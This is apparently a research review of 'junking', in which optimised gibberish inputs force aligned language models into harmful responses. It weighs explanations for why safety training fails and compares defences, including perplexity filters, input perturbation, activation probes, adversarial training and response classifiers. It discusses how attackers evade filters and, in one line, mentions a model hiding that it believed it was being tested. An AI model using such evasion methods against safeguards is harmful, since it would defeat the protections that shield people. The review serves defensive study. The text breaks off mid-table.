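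Alignment is shallow when, for a given request, most of the sum comes from the first few values of *i*. Training could be shallow without producing a separation if it suppressed harmful openings equally after every input. If it instead suppressed every token of a harmful response, but only after a recognised request, it would produce a separation and not be shallow.

Measuring *S* on finished junk sequences would be misleading. The search selects inputs that make the target likely under the aligned model, and these inputs may work less well on the base model. Suppression could then appear negative even if safety training had made junking harder. A fair test would run the search on both models with the same budget and compare the best loss from each.

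Whether a model refuses could also be independent of how likely its input is. A model can calculate that its input is extremely improbable, but ordinary safety training does not teach it to refuse for that reason. Getting it to do so requires a separate rule or further training.

### Four explanations of junking

One explanation is that safety training teaches the model to refuse when it detects a harmful request, and a junk sequence doesn't contain a request it can recognise. Measurements of the refusal direction after gibberish suffixes fit this explanation, but they come from inputs that contain a request as well as the gibberish.

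According to the shallow alignment explanation, safety training shaped only the opening tokens of a response. Junking forces exactly those tokens, and the model then produces the rest because it tends to continue a text.

A third explanation is that safety training data contain no gibberish. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, use the term "mismatched generalisation" for cases where a model's capabilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this mismatch to models learning capabilities from far more text than they learn safety behaviour from. But the usual examples, such as requests in an unusual encoding, resemble something in the pretraining data. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) includes this condition in its definition, which refers to unfamiliar inputs "within the broad pretraining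 corpus". Junk sequences are improbable under pretraining too. The explanation therefore works only if the model also processes gibberish systematically, as Duan and colleagues' translatable strings suggest it can.

Finally, training may have made harmful continuations unlikely without removing them. Wolf and colleagues' theorem describes this case, in which a sufficiently informative prompt makes up for any reduction that leaves the probability above zero.

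The explanations lead to different expectations for experiments with gibberish inputs.

| Explanation | Harmful and harmless targets | Aligned and base models | Refusal after the target's first words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal needs a recognised request | About equally easy | About equally easy | Only if the model also recognises harm in its own output |
| Training shaped only the opening | Harmful openings harder, if the effect carries over to gibberish | Aligned model harder at the opening, similar afterwards | Rare |
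| Training data contain no gibberish | About equally easy | About equally easy | Rare, unless recovery generalises to this context |
| Harmful text is unlikely but not removed | Harmful targets somewhat harder | Aligned model somewhat harder | Possible at any point |

These predictions assume that the harmful and harmless targets are equally likely under the base model. They also don't account for chat models' tendency to ask for clarification when given gibberish, which would make any other target harder to force.

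The results on targets favour the explanations based on recognition and missing data. Cherepanova and Zou's comparison makes it unlikely that training greatly reduced the probability of toxic text after every input, although a moderate reduction is still possible.

No study seems to have run the same junking search on both base and aligned models, so there is no direct evidence of how they compare. Meade and colleagues' results show that the kind of safety training affects how well suffixes work. One possible explanation is that preference training lowers the probability of harmful text more broadly, but it might also make the model better at recognising a request despite the gibberish beside it.

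The evidence on later refusals is mostly anecdotal. Rando and Vaiter do not count how many of their failures were refusals that came after the target's opening. Geiping and colleagues saw Llama 2 swear and then object to its own language, so the model can react to what it has just written. This is evidence against the strictest version of the shallow explanation, in which safety training changes only the opening of a response.

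Some of the explanations are compatible. The model could fail to recognise a request because its training data lacked gibberish, and recognition could control only the opening. Recognition and missing data are particularly hard to tell apart because they give the same predictions for both comparisons in the table. Separating them requires an unreadable input whose request the model demonstrably understands. If the model refused such inputs as reliably as plain requests, recognition would be the deciding factor. If it complied, its safety training would have failed to generalise to them. Duan and colleagues' method of checking understanding with questions could show that the model understands such an input, but they applied it to harmless text.

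Testing junking on the model that Qi and colleagues trained to recover from harmful openings could help separate shallow training from missing data as explanations. If junking normally succeeds because nothing restrains the model after its opening, the recovery training should greatly reduce harmful responses, even when a search can still force the opening. If the main cause is the lack of gibberish in training, the improvement might disappear, because every harmful opening in the recovery examples followed a readable request. Researchers would also need to count refusals that occur after the target's first words, which the existing junking results do not provide.

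## Tests of filters that score how likely an input is

A perplexity filter is software, separate from the model's training, that calculates how likely an input is as text and blocks inputs that are too unlikely. In tests from 2025 and 2026, such filters caught 68 to 100 per cent of inputs that contained optimised gibberish and wrongly flagged 0 to 12 per cent of ordinary inputs. As of December 2026, no study seems to have tested a filter on junk sequences, but Rando and Vaiter measured a wide gap in perplexity between their sequences and ordinary conversation, so a filter should catch such sequences easily.

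### How a perplexity filter works

The filter scores inputs with a language model, which can be the model it protects or a much smaller one. A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the scoring model gives it. A token with a probability of 0.05 has a surprise of 3, and one with a probability of 0.00005 has a surprise of about 10. The average surprise over the whole input is the logarithm of its perplexity.

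Developers choose a threshold by scoring a collection of ordinary prompts. If they can accept false alarms on 1 per cent of prompts, they set the threshold so that 1 per cent of the collection scores above it. The filter then either blocks new inputs that score above the threshold or sends them for review.

A likelihood filter scores how probable an input is as text, not how harmful it is. Its developers need no list of forbidden subjects or examples of attacks, and a threat and a recipe get similar scores if both are in ordinary English. This suits junk sequences, which are very unlikely as text but may contain nothing that a classifier based on meaning could recognise.

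An average over the whole input can hide a short passage of gibberish. Suppose that a document of 2,000 tokens contains 1,900 ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 3 and 100 gibberish tokens with an average surprise of 10. The average for the document is

$$\frac{1{,}900\times 3+100\times 10}{2{,}000}=3.35$$

The gibberish has raised the perplexity only from about 20 to 29, which is well within the range of ordinary text. Many filters therefore score short windows of *w* tokens and use the highest average:

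$$s(x)=\max_j\;\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1}-\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A 20-token window inside the gibberish has an average surprise of 10, however long the rest of the document is. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* narrows the search to individual suspicious tokens, taking their neighbours into account.

Windows also make false alarms more likely for long inputs. Suppose one ordinary window in 10,000 exceeds the threshold and the windows are independent. A prompt with ten windows then triggers a false alarm about 0.1 per cent of the time, and a document with 1,000 windows does so nearly 10 per cent of the time. A threshold set on short questions could therefore cause too many false alarms for people who upload reports.

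### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a filter with 16-token windows alongside six other defences. They set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of 805 ordinary instructions. The filter blocked all 100 harmful requests that carried a gibberish suffix and none of 100 harmless prompts. Without a defence, Vicuna 7B responded harmfully 32 per cent of the time to requests with the suffix and 7 per cent of the time to the plain requests.

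All 100 requests carried the same suffix, and the windows that cover it get similar scores whatever request comes before it. The perfect detection rate is therefore close to the result of a single trial repeated 100 times. A simpler rule, which looked for odd tokens without using a language model, blocked none of these prompts at the same 1 per cent setting. The language model's probabilities evidently provided information that this rule lacked.

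*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports more varied results. Researchers at Google scored emails that contained hidden instructions and unreadable tokens from an automated search. They used harmless emails to set the filter's threshold. The filter caught 75 per cent of the attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash with no false alarms, and 68 per cent of those on Gemini 1.5 Pro with false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless emails. It caught 90 per cent of the attacks that the search had fitted to a smaller Google model, with false alarms on 0.6 per cent. Scoring text in windows of 20 tokens gave the best balance between detection and false alarms.

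In a separate experiment on Gemini 2.0, the same kind of search still succeeded 98 per cent of the time with a perplexity filter in place. The example printed for that model is mostly readable, with a short unreadable ending, which may explain some of the difference. Junk sequences are unreadable throughout, so they should be easier to detect than these emails.

Results on harmless prompts vary just as much. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a perplexity filter accepted 88 per cent of harmless prompts about writing, reasoning and general knowledge, while two other safeguards accepted 98 per cent. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports false alarms on a collection of general instructions, but none on collections of school mathematics problems and programming tasks.

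These figures cannot be used to rank the filters, because the studies used different scoring models, thresholds and prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not on a common scale, so a developer who replaces the scoring model has to set the threshold again. Other defences are also hard to compare. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 272 studies of attacks and defences and concluded that a measured success rate depends on the model, settings, sample of prompts and judge, as well as on the method.

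### The first filters

Two groups tested perplexity filters in August and September 2023, soon after Zou and colleagues published their attack. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored prompts with GPT-2. They generated 20 gibberish suffixes for each of 67 harmful requests and compared the resulting prompts with about 175,000 ordinary ones from seven sources. Nearly 90 per cent of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000.

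A perplexity threshold alone was not enough, because some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier, made up of many small decision trees, on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 test prompts with gibberish suffixes, but none of 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

The added feature may not work as well for other attacks. All the suffixes came from one search with the same settings, and each followed a short request, so the attacks had similar lengths. The classifier could learn to identify attacks as highly unlikely texts of about that length. A junk sequence of 100 tokens would probably be longer than most of its examples, and developers might have to retrain the classifier to catch it. Each of the 67 requests also had 20 suffixes, so the classifier was trained on many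 of the test requests with other suffixes, unless the researchers kept all the prompts for a request together when they divided the data.

The data also show that a filter measures predictability, not meaning. The researchers' search started from a suffix of 20 exclamation marks. Requests that still had this suffix did not overcome the model's refusals, and they scored below 18 because a repeated token is easy to predict. A junking search starts from a similar string, so a filter would probably accept the starting point and flag the input only after the search had replaced some of the exclamation marks.

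In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues had each of five chat models score how unlikely its own inputs were. They set the threshold at the highest score of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so that the filter would accept all of those requests and leave them to the model's safety training. Of the prompts with a gibberish suffix, the filter caught every one when it scored windows of ten tokens, but missed 1 per cent for one model when it scored whole prompts.

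The false alarms were a bigger problem. The table shows the percentage of ordinary instructions that each version of the filter flagged.

| Scoring model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Guanaco 7B | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| ChatGLM 6B | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| MPT 7B Chat | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Average | 6.3 | 8.9 |

The choice of threshold probably explains much of this. AdvBench requests are short, tidy English sentences, while ordinary instructions include lists, names, code and fragments. A threshold based on AdvBench requests will be too low for many ordinary instructions. Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this by basing their threshold on ordinary instructions, but they warn that a threshold with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on one collection of harmless prompts did not keep that rate on others.

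### Why most alarms would be false

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are junk sequences. A filter that catches 99 per cent of them raises 99 correct alarms. If it also flags 0.5 per cent of the other 999,900 prompts, it raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct.

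In general, if junk sequences make up a share *π* of all prompts, and the filter has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

In the next table, the million prompts and the 99 per cent detection rate stay the same, and only the false-alarm rate changes. The last row uses the average false-alarm rate that Jain and colleagues measured for ten-token windows.

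| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 99 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 8.9% | 88,991 | 99 | 0.1% |

In every row but the first, halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double the share of alarms that are correct. Catching the one junk sequence still missed would hardly help, because it would add only one correct alarm.

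Published tests are too small to establish a false-alarm rate as low as 0.01 per cent. When a filter flags none of 100 harmless prompts, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 per cent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, researchers would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a single alarm. A company with real traffic could easily collect that many, but reviewers would have to confirm that they were harmless.

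A filter's practical value depends on what happens after an alarm. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop one ordinary prompt in ten, but suggest sending flagged prompts to other defences or using them to identify malicious users. Suppose a slower second check keeps 90 per cent of the correct alarms in the example and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones. About 89 junk sequences and 50 harmless prompts would remain, so nearly two thirds of the final alarms would be correct. The slower check would have run on only 5,100 prompts out of a million. This calculation assumes that harmless prompts the filter flags are no more likely than other harmless prompts to fail the second check.

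### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms affect some users more than others. Alon and Kamfonas found that the ordinary prompts with high scores were single words and short phrases, especially those with non-English tokens, mathematical expressions, program code, misspellings or unusual symbols. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* adds web addresses to the list. Serial numbers, passwords and other identifiers should also cause false alarms, since people often design them to be hard to predict.

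*SelfGrader* reports no false alarms on mathematics and programming, but this is only partly reassuring. The mathematics problems are word problems in plain English, and the programming tasks are neat functions with written descriptions. A developer asking for help may instead paste an error log full of memory addresses, or code in a little-used language.

A single typing error can make a filter flag an ordinary sentence. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example "This film is good", which has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. Changing the last word to "goodd" raises it to 1,045. Alon and Kamfonas's best simple threshold was 997, so a filter that used it would accept the correct sentence and flag the misspelt one. In a longer prompt, the error would affect the overall average less but could still dominate the average of a short window. If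 an error adds 10 to the total surprise, it raises the average of a 200-token prompt by 0.05 and that of a ten-token window by 1. Shorter windows are therefore better at detecting short gibberish but also more likely to flag typing errors.

These filters are also likely to raise more false alarms for speakers of languages that are rare in the scoring model's training data. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, performed worse on multilingual text with GPT-2 than with GPT-Neo, a larger model with more varied training data. That is a different task, but it depends on the same kind of score.

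An overall false-alarm rate can hide such a difference. If 95 per cent of a service's prompts are in English, and the filter wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of those but 0.5 per cent of all prompts, then it wrongly flags 4.3 per cent of prompts in other languages, about 14 times the English rate. Developers could set separate thresholds for different languages and kinds of text, but each threshold would need its own collection of ordinary prompts, and rare languages have the least text to collect.

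In Alon and Kamfonas's data, GPT-2 gave no usable score to some one-word replies, such as "yes" and "thanks", because it had no earlier tokens to predict them from. Such replies make sense within a conversation, so a filter would work better if it scored them with the earlier messages as context or skipped them. Skipping them should weaken protection against junking only slightly, since the known junk sequences are 100 tokens long.

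### Closing one route

Harmful prompts in fluent language pass these filters. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity detector on 100 such prompts, and it flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. They tried each prompt with six models at every threshold, and 346 of the 3,000 results were harmful responses. They consider this a failure of deployment rather than design, because the filter still works against the attacks its developers built it for.

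A defence that stops only one kind of attack can still be worthwhile if its drawbacks are small. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* suggests that a well-implemented filter might add no computation, because the protected model, in processing an input, already calculates most of the probabilities the filter needs. The main drawback is false alarms.

A filter also makes the attacker's search harder, because an input has to be likely as text as well as effective. Jain and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker full knowledge of the filter and including perplexity in the search. The windowed filter still caught about 80 per cent of the resulting prompts. When they gave perplexity more weight, the suffixes worked no better than no suffix. This is good evidence that the search methods available in 2023 could not easily meet both requirements, but it is little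 evidence about newer methods.

Rando and Vaiter's search, which tries five random tokens at each step, would probably struggle too. If the filter accepted only 1 per cent of the vocabulary, about 95 per cent of steps would offer no acceptable token. The search could still make progress, but it would need many more steps, and the filter might block some routes to an effective sequence by rejecting inputs along the way. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

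A likelihood filter makes the attack harder but does not prove that a model is safe. If ordinary text has a perplexity of 20, about 20<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>130</sup>, of the 10<sup>450</sup> possible 100-token inputs are typical text. A strict filter would therefore exclude nearly all inputs, but the 10<sup>130</sup> that remain would still far outnumber the harmful openings anyone could want. Only experiments can show whether any of these inputs can force a given opening without containing a readable request. If the search had to use readable text, other defences could at least examine its meaning.

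### The model behind the filter

A perplexity filter can block an input before it reaches the model, but it doesn't change how the model responds to inputs that pass. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 optimised prompts in fluent language through their filter. It blocked none of them, so the user would have received the same responses as from the undefended model.

The same applies to a junk sequence that the filter misses or that someone gives to an unfiltered model. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a filter, and Pratap and colleagues note that models on people's own computers generally lack the moderation that companies add to their online services. Filtering also does not fix the failure of safety training.

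## Tests of defences that alter the input, read activations or retrain the model

Perplexity filters use only the improbability of optimised gibberish. Such strings are also fragile, so a defence can stop them from working by altering the input slightly. Other defences act on the model's activations, retrain the model or judge the meaning of its response.

### Breaking a string by changing it

Changing a single token disabled more than 70 per cent of the successful strings that Cherepanova and Zou tested. Removing or replacing two tokens disabled over 90 per cent, and rearranging four disabled over 95 per cent. Removing all the punctuation, which most of the strings for Llama 2 contained, disabled 97 per cent.

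These figures probably overstate how much such changes would protect a model. The researchers counted a string as disabled if the model no longer produced the exact target text, but an attacker would not mind a few different words. In the junking study, Mistral gave a fully harmful response whose opening was 64 characters away from the target.

Cherepanova and Zou suggest removing punctuation as a simple defence but did not measure its effect on ordinary prompts. Removing punctuation would turn "1.5" into "15" and break most computer code. An attacker who knew about the defence could also search for strings without punctuation.

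They mention two gentler alternatives, paraphrasing and retokenisation. In paraphrasing, another language model rewrites the input before the protected model processes it. This preserves the meaning of an ordinary question, but a junk sequence has no readable meaning to preserve and probably loses the exact tokens it depends on. Retokenisation keeps the same characters but splits them into different tokens, such as "wea" and "ther" instead of "weather".

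### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM is a defence that relies on the fragility of adversarial inputs. It makes several copies of the input, changes random characters in each and runs the model on all of them. If most of the responses are refusals or otherwise harmless, it returns one of those.

Suppose a gibberish string has a 30 per cent chance of surviving the changes to any one copy. With a majority vote over nine copies, it gets through about 10 per cent of the time. If heavier changes reduce its chance per copy to 10 per cent, it gets through about once in 1,100 attempts. But this assumes that all strings are equally fragile. If 30 per cent of strings survived every change and the rest survived none, voting would still let 30 per cent through.

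The strings in these fragility tests had 20 tokens, whereas junk sequences have 100, so a defence that alters 5 per cent of the tokens would change one token in a test string and five in a junk sequence. If a junk sequence had a 30 per cent chance of surviving each change, it would survive all five only 0.2 per cent of the time. But each token may matter less in a longer sequence, and with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each change, it would survive all five 59 per cent of the time. Rando and Vaiter tested none of these defences, and their data on single-token changes cover only the best of five replacements, so the true survival rate could be anywhere in this range.

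### What altering prompts costs

Hong and colleagues compared nine defences on 11 models, using 100 harmful requests and a separate set of harmless tasks. They ran 16 attacks on six hosted models, which they reached through companies' online services, and 20 attacks on five open models, which they ran themselves. The table shows three defences that alter or reconstruct prompts. Its columns on harmless tasks give changes in percentage points. Like SmoothLLM, JailGuard runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt, but it flags the prompt if the responses differ too much.

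| Defence | Models | Harmful responses, before and after (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy | Instructions followed | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Hosted | 26.5 → 22.8 | −2.8 | −9.7 | 104 |
| SmoothLLM | Open | 37.9 → 30.5 | +1.4 | −13.9 | 104 |
| JailGuard | Hosted | 26.6 → 16.5 | −18.2 | −12.4 | 80 |
| JailGuard | Open | 37.9 → 17.5 | −11.0 | −19.2 | 80 |
| Back-translation | Hosted | 26.5 → 4.6 | −78.5 | −60.0 | 15 |
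| Back-translation | Open | 37.9 → 10.3 | −58.7 | −39.2 | 15 |

SmoothLLM gave the least protection of the three and took the longest. However, these averages are weak evidence about gibberish attacks. Most of the attacks used readable or encoded requests, and there is no reason to expect these to be fragile. None of the attacks on hosted models used an optimised gibberish suffix, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient was only one of the 20 attacks on open models.

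These tests are better evidence about side effects. On open models, SmoothLLM turned 9.1 per cent of responses from safe to harmful, perhaps because models find it harder to recognise a misspelt request as harmful. The net improvement was about seven points, so it turned roughly 16 per cent from harmful to safe. Damaging a junk sequence should carry less of this risk, because it does not leave a harmful request behind.

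Back-translation should in principle work well against junking. The protected model writes a response, and a language model then guesses what request would have led to it. If the protected model refuses the guessed request, the user gets a refusal. If a junk sequence produced a plan for theft, the guess would be a readable request for such a plan, which safety training covers.

But the version that Hong and colleagues tested severely impaired ordinary use. On hosted models, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 89 to about 11 per cent, less than guessing would achieve with four options. One likely reason is that a single-letter response contains almost no information from which to reconstruct the question. A practical version would have to return the original response whenever the guessed request was harmless.

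### Weakening the strongest attention links

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that gibberish suffixes dominate the attention at the template tokens just before the response. They used this finding to build a defence that requires no training. It ranks all the attention links from the user's text to those template tokens by score and reduces the contribution of the top 1 per cent to a tenth. It can be applied without identifying which part of the message, if any, is gibberish.

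They tested it on about 1,500 harmful requests with gibberish suffixes, chosen so that about 60 per cent of the attacks succeeded beforehand. The last two columns show performance on general instructions and on multiple-choice questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success | General instructions | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
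| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

This is a much better trade-off between safety and usefulness than the prompt-altering defences achieved, although it was tested on a narrower set of attacks. The wording of ordinary responses changed (their overlap with the originals was between 0.55 and 0.70, where 1 means identical), but their quality hardly fell.

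The suffixes were ready-made, so the test does not show how the defence would perform against suffixes fitted to the altered model. The defence also relies on competition between a suffix and a request. When the suffix loses influence, the request regains some and the model refuses. In a junk sequence, all the strongest links come from gibberish, so weakening them would reveal no request. The defence could still work by disrupting the sequence, as changing its tokens might, and the model would then probably reply that it did not understand.

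### Monitoring activations

An activation monitor flags suspicious activation patterns without changing the model's computation. Melamed and colleagues trained sparse probes that can distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones, but the probes may detect only that a prompt is unusual. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate would also make most alarms false.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that looks for harmful content instead. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their probe computes a score at every token from the activations of all the model's layers, and positive scores indicate harm. During training, it averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

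$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}\left(w\cdot\psi_{t-k}+b\right)$$

Here *ψ* is the list of activations at a token, and *w* and *b* are the weights and the constant that the probe learns. Averaging prevents isolated high scores from causing alarms. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the probe classifies the passage as harmless. If all 16 tokens score 1, the average is 1, and the probe classifies the passage as harmful.

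Each training conversation has a single label, although a harmful conversation may begin innocently. The researchers therefore weighted the loss at each position in proportion to the exponential of its average score, so a position with an average of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with −3. As a result, the probe is penalised very little for giving low scores to the harmless start of a harmful conversation, but heavily for giving high scores in a harmless conversation.

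The researchers set the probe's threshold to refuse 0.1 per cent of a collection of real conversations. At that threshold, attacks succeeded about 1.4 per cent of the time across about 7,000 conversations from people trying to get past the safeguards. The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, some 21,000 times fewer than a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

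A probe of this kind could detect junking at two points. If the junk sequence is a garbled request, the probe might find a harmful subject in the activations that the sequence produces. Otherwise, it can react once the model begins to write the harmful response. In Yang, Zhao and Li's experiments, when attackers forced the first words of a response, the model's harmfulness score stayed high after its refusal score had fallen. A monitor for harmful content may therefore still work when one for refusal would not.

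In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Lindsey also explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *Technical primer* (AISI, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

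*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to inspect activations directly. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

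The researchers have released versions for popular open models, which could help in studying junking. If a description taken after a junk sequence, but before the model had written anything, mentioned theft, the sequence would probably be a garbled request for help with theft. Other methods would be needed to confirm this, because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

### Retraining on strings, activations or harmful states

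Retraining could remove the weakness that the other defences work around. Rando and Vaiter propose adding junk sequences to safety training, partly to avoid the running costs of external detectors. This would be a form of adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that defeat the model and then train it to respond safely to them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{x}\;-\log p_\theta(r\mid x)$$

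Here *θ* is the model's weights and *r* is a safe response. The inner step searches for the input *x* that makes the safe response least likely, and the outer step changes the weights to make that response likely again. In practice, the search finds bad inputs but not necessarily the worst one.

The search results for Llama 2 give a rough estimate of the computation needed. Counting failed searches, the study needed about 95,000 evaluations for each successful sequence, so finding 1,000 sequences would take about 95 million evaluations, or 12 billion tokens at roughly 130 tokens per evaluation. A company could manage that, since Meta pretrained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. But the developers would have to repeat the search after each round of training, because the sequences that work might have changed.

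Changing the model's response to gibberish it has not been trained on is harder. Training on 1,000 sequences covers almost none of the 10<sup>450</sup> possible inputs of 100 tokens. The model might memorise those sequences, or it might learn a general response to gibberish, such as asking for clarification. A general response would protect against many more strings but could cause false alarms when people paste in serial numbers or write in rare languages.

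Two tests would distinguish these outcomes. The first would try other sequences found by the same search on the original model. A model that had only memorised the training sequences would still respond harmfully to these, while one that had learned a habit should not. The second would run a new search on the retrained model, which might find sequences that work despite the habit. If, for example, the original search succeeded on 62 per cent of targets and the new one on 60 per cent, the training would have changed which sequences work but left the model almost as vulnerable to the search.

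Some indirect evidence suggests that the benefits of training can carry over to new strings. Duan and colleagues found that models trained on unreadable versions of mathematics problems became better at solving new ones. Qi and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, with no gibberish in the training data, and this halved the success of gibberish suffixes. Model size may also help. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, although size alone did not reliably make models more robust.

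Latent adversarial training does not search for strings at all. It changes the model's activations directly and trains the model to respond safely despite the changes:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;-\log p_\theta(r\mid h+\delta)$$

where *h* is the model's activations for a prompt and *δ* is a change no larger than *ε*. A gibberish string can influence the response only through activations. If the model responded safely after every change of this size, it would also do so after every string whose effect was no larger, including strings that nobody had yet found. Unfortunately, training can try only some of the possible changes, and a large *ε* may make the model less useful.

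The defence is also limited against junking because its training prompts are usually harmful requests. A gibberish suffix changes the activations for a request, but a junk sequence contains no request, so its activations may lie much further than *ε* from those of the training prompts. Training would probably have to start from gibberish prompts as well.

Circuit breaking aims at the harmful output instead. Developers run the model on harmful text and train its activations to point away from those of the original model, while keeping its activations on ordinary text nearly the same. In outline, the loss is

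$$L=\max\bigl(0,\cos(h_\theta(y),h_0(y))\bigr)+\lambda\,\lVert h_\theta(z)-h_0(z)\rVert$$

where *y* is harmful text, *z* is ordinary text, *h*<sub>0</sub> gives the original model's activations, and *λ* sets how strongly to preserve them. When such a model starts to write something harmful, its internal state should go off course, and the text should become a refusal or nonsense.

This approach seems the best suited of the three to junking, because it does not depend on recognising the input. But it assumes that the activations behind a harmful response are much the same after a junk sequence as after a plain request. If they differ, the training may not affect the activations that follow junk. Hong and colleagues tested only defences that leave the model's weights unchanged, so their comparison does not cover adversarial training or circuit breaking.

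### Classifiers that read the response

An input classifier that judges meaning gets little information from a junk sequence. But an output classifier judges almost the same text as it would after a plain request, because junking succeeds only if the model writes something harmful, usually beginning with a readable sentence that names the task.

How a classifier judges meaning makes a large difference. Hong and colleagues tested a simple output filter that checks for refusals and forbidden phrases from a list. It reduced harmful responses to less than 3 per cent, but cut multiple-choice accuracy by 61 percentage points on hosted models and 34 on open ones.

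Anthropic's trained classifiers cause far fewer false alarms. The previous generation checked the input and the output separately, so some attacks succeeded by disguising the harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the response together with the conversation that led to it. It runs while the model is writing, so it can stop a harmful response before it is complete.

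This was more accurate but needed more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive first stage that checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the main classifier. In the final version, the first stage is their activation probe, which passes on about 5.5 per cent of conversations. The system then uses a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores to decide whether to block them.

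The researchers paid people to try to bypass each version's defences. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
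|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The final system blocked 500 conversations in a million. Some of those were presumably harmful, so its false-alarm rate on this traffic was at most 0.05 per cent. A perplexity filter set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary prompts would raise about 10,000 false alarms in the same million.

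The difference in robustness is less certain. The final system's rate comes from one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend to 0.028 per thousand, which is above the rate for the oldest system. The improvement is clearer for attacks that got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail. Nobody found one against the final system, whereas four were found against the oldest. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal attacks on the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

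These classifiers cover a narrow range of subjects. Many of the targets in the junking study concern ordinary crimes, such as stealing from a charity, and a classifier for weapons of mass destruction would not be designed to block them. A classifier that covered more subjects would probably cause more false alarms, because ordinary conversations would come close to a forbidden subject more often.

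Junking might also remove part of the exchange classifier's advantage. Reading the whole conversation helps when the input makes clear what a disguised response means, but an unreadable input provides no such context, so the classifier would have to rely mostly on the response.

### How the defences compare

The studies used different attacks, models and measures of harm, so their results can't be used to rank the defences. The table gives the most relevant figures for each kind of defence, with Qi and colleagues' recovery training as the example of retraining.

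| Defence | What it acts on | Running cost | Effect on ordinary use | Results against attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
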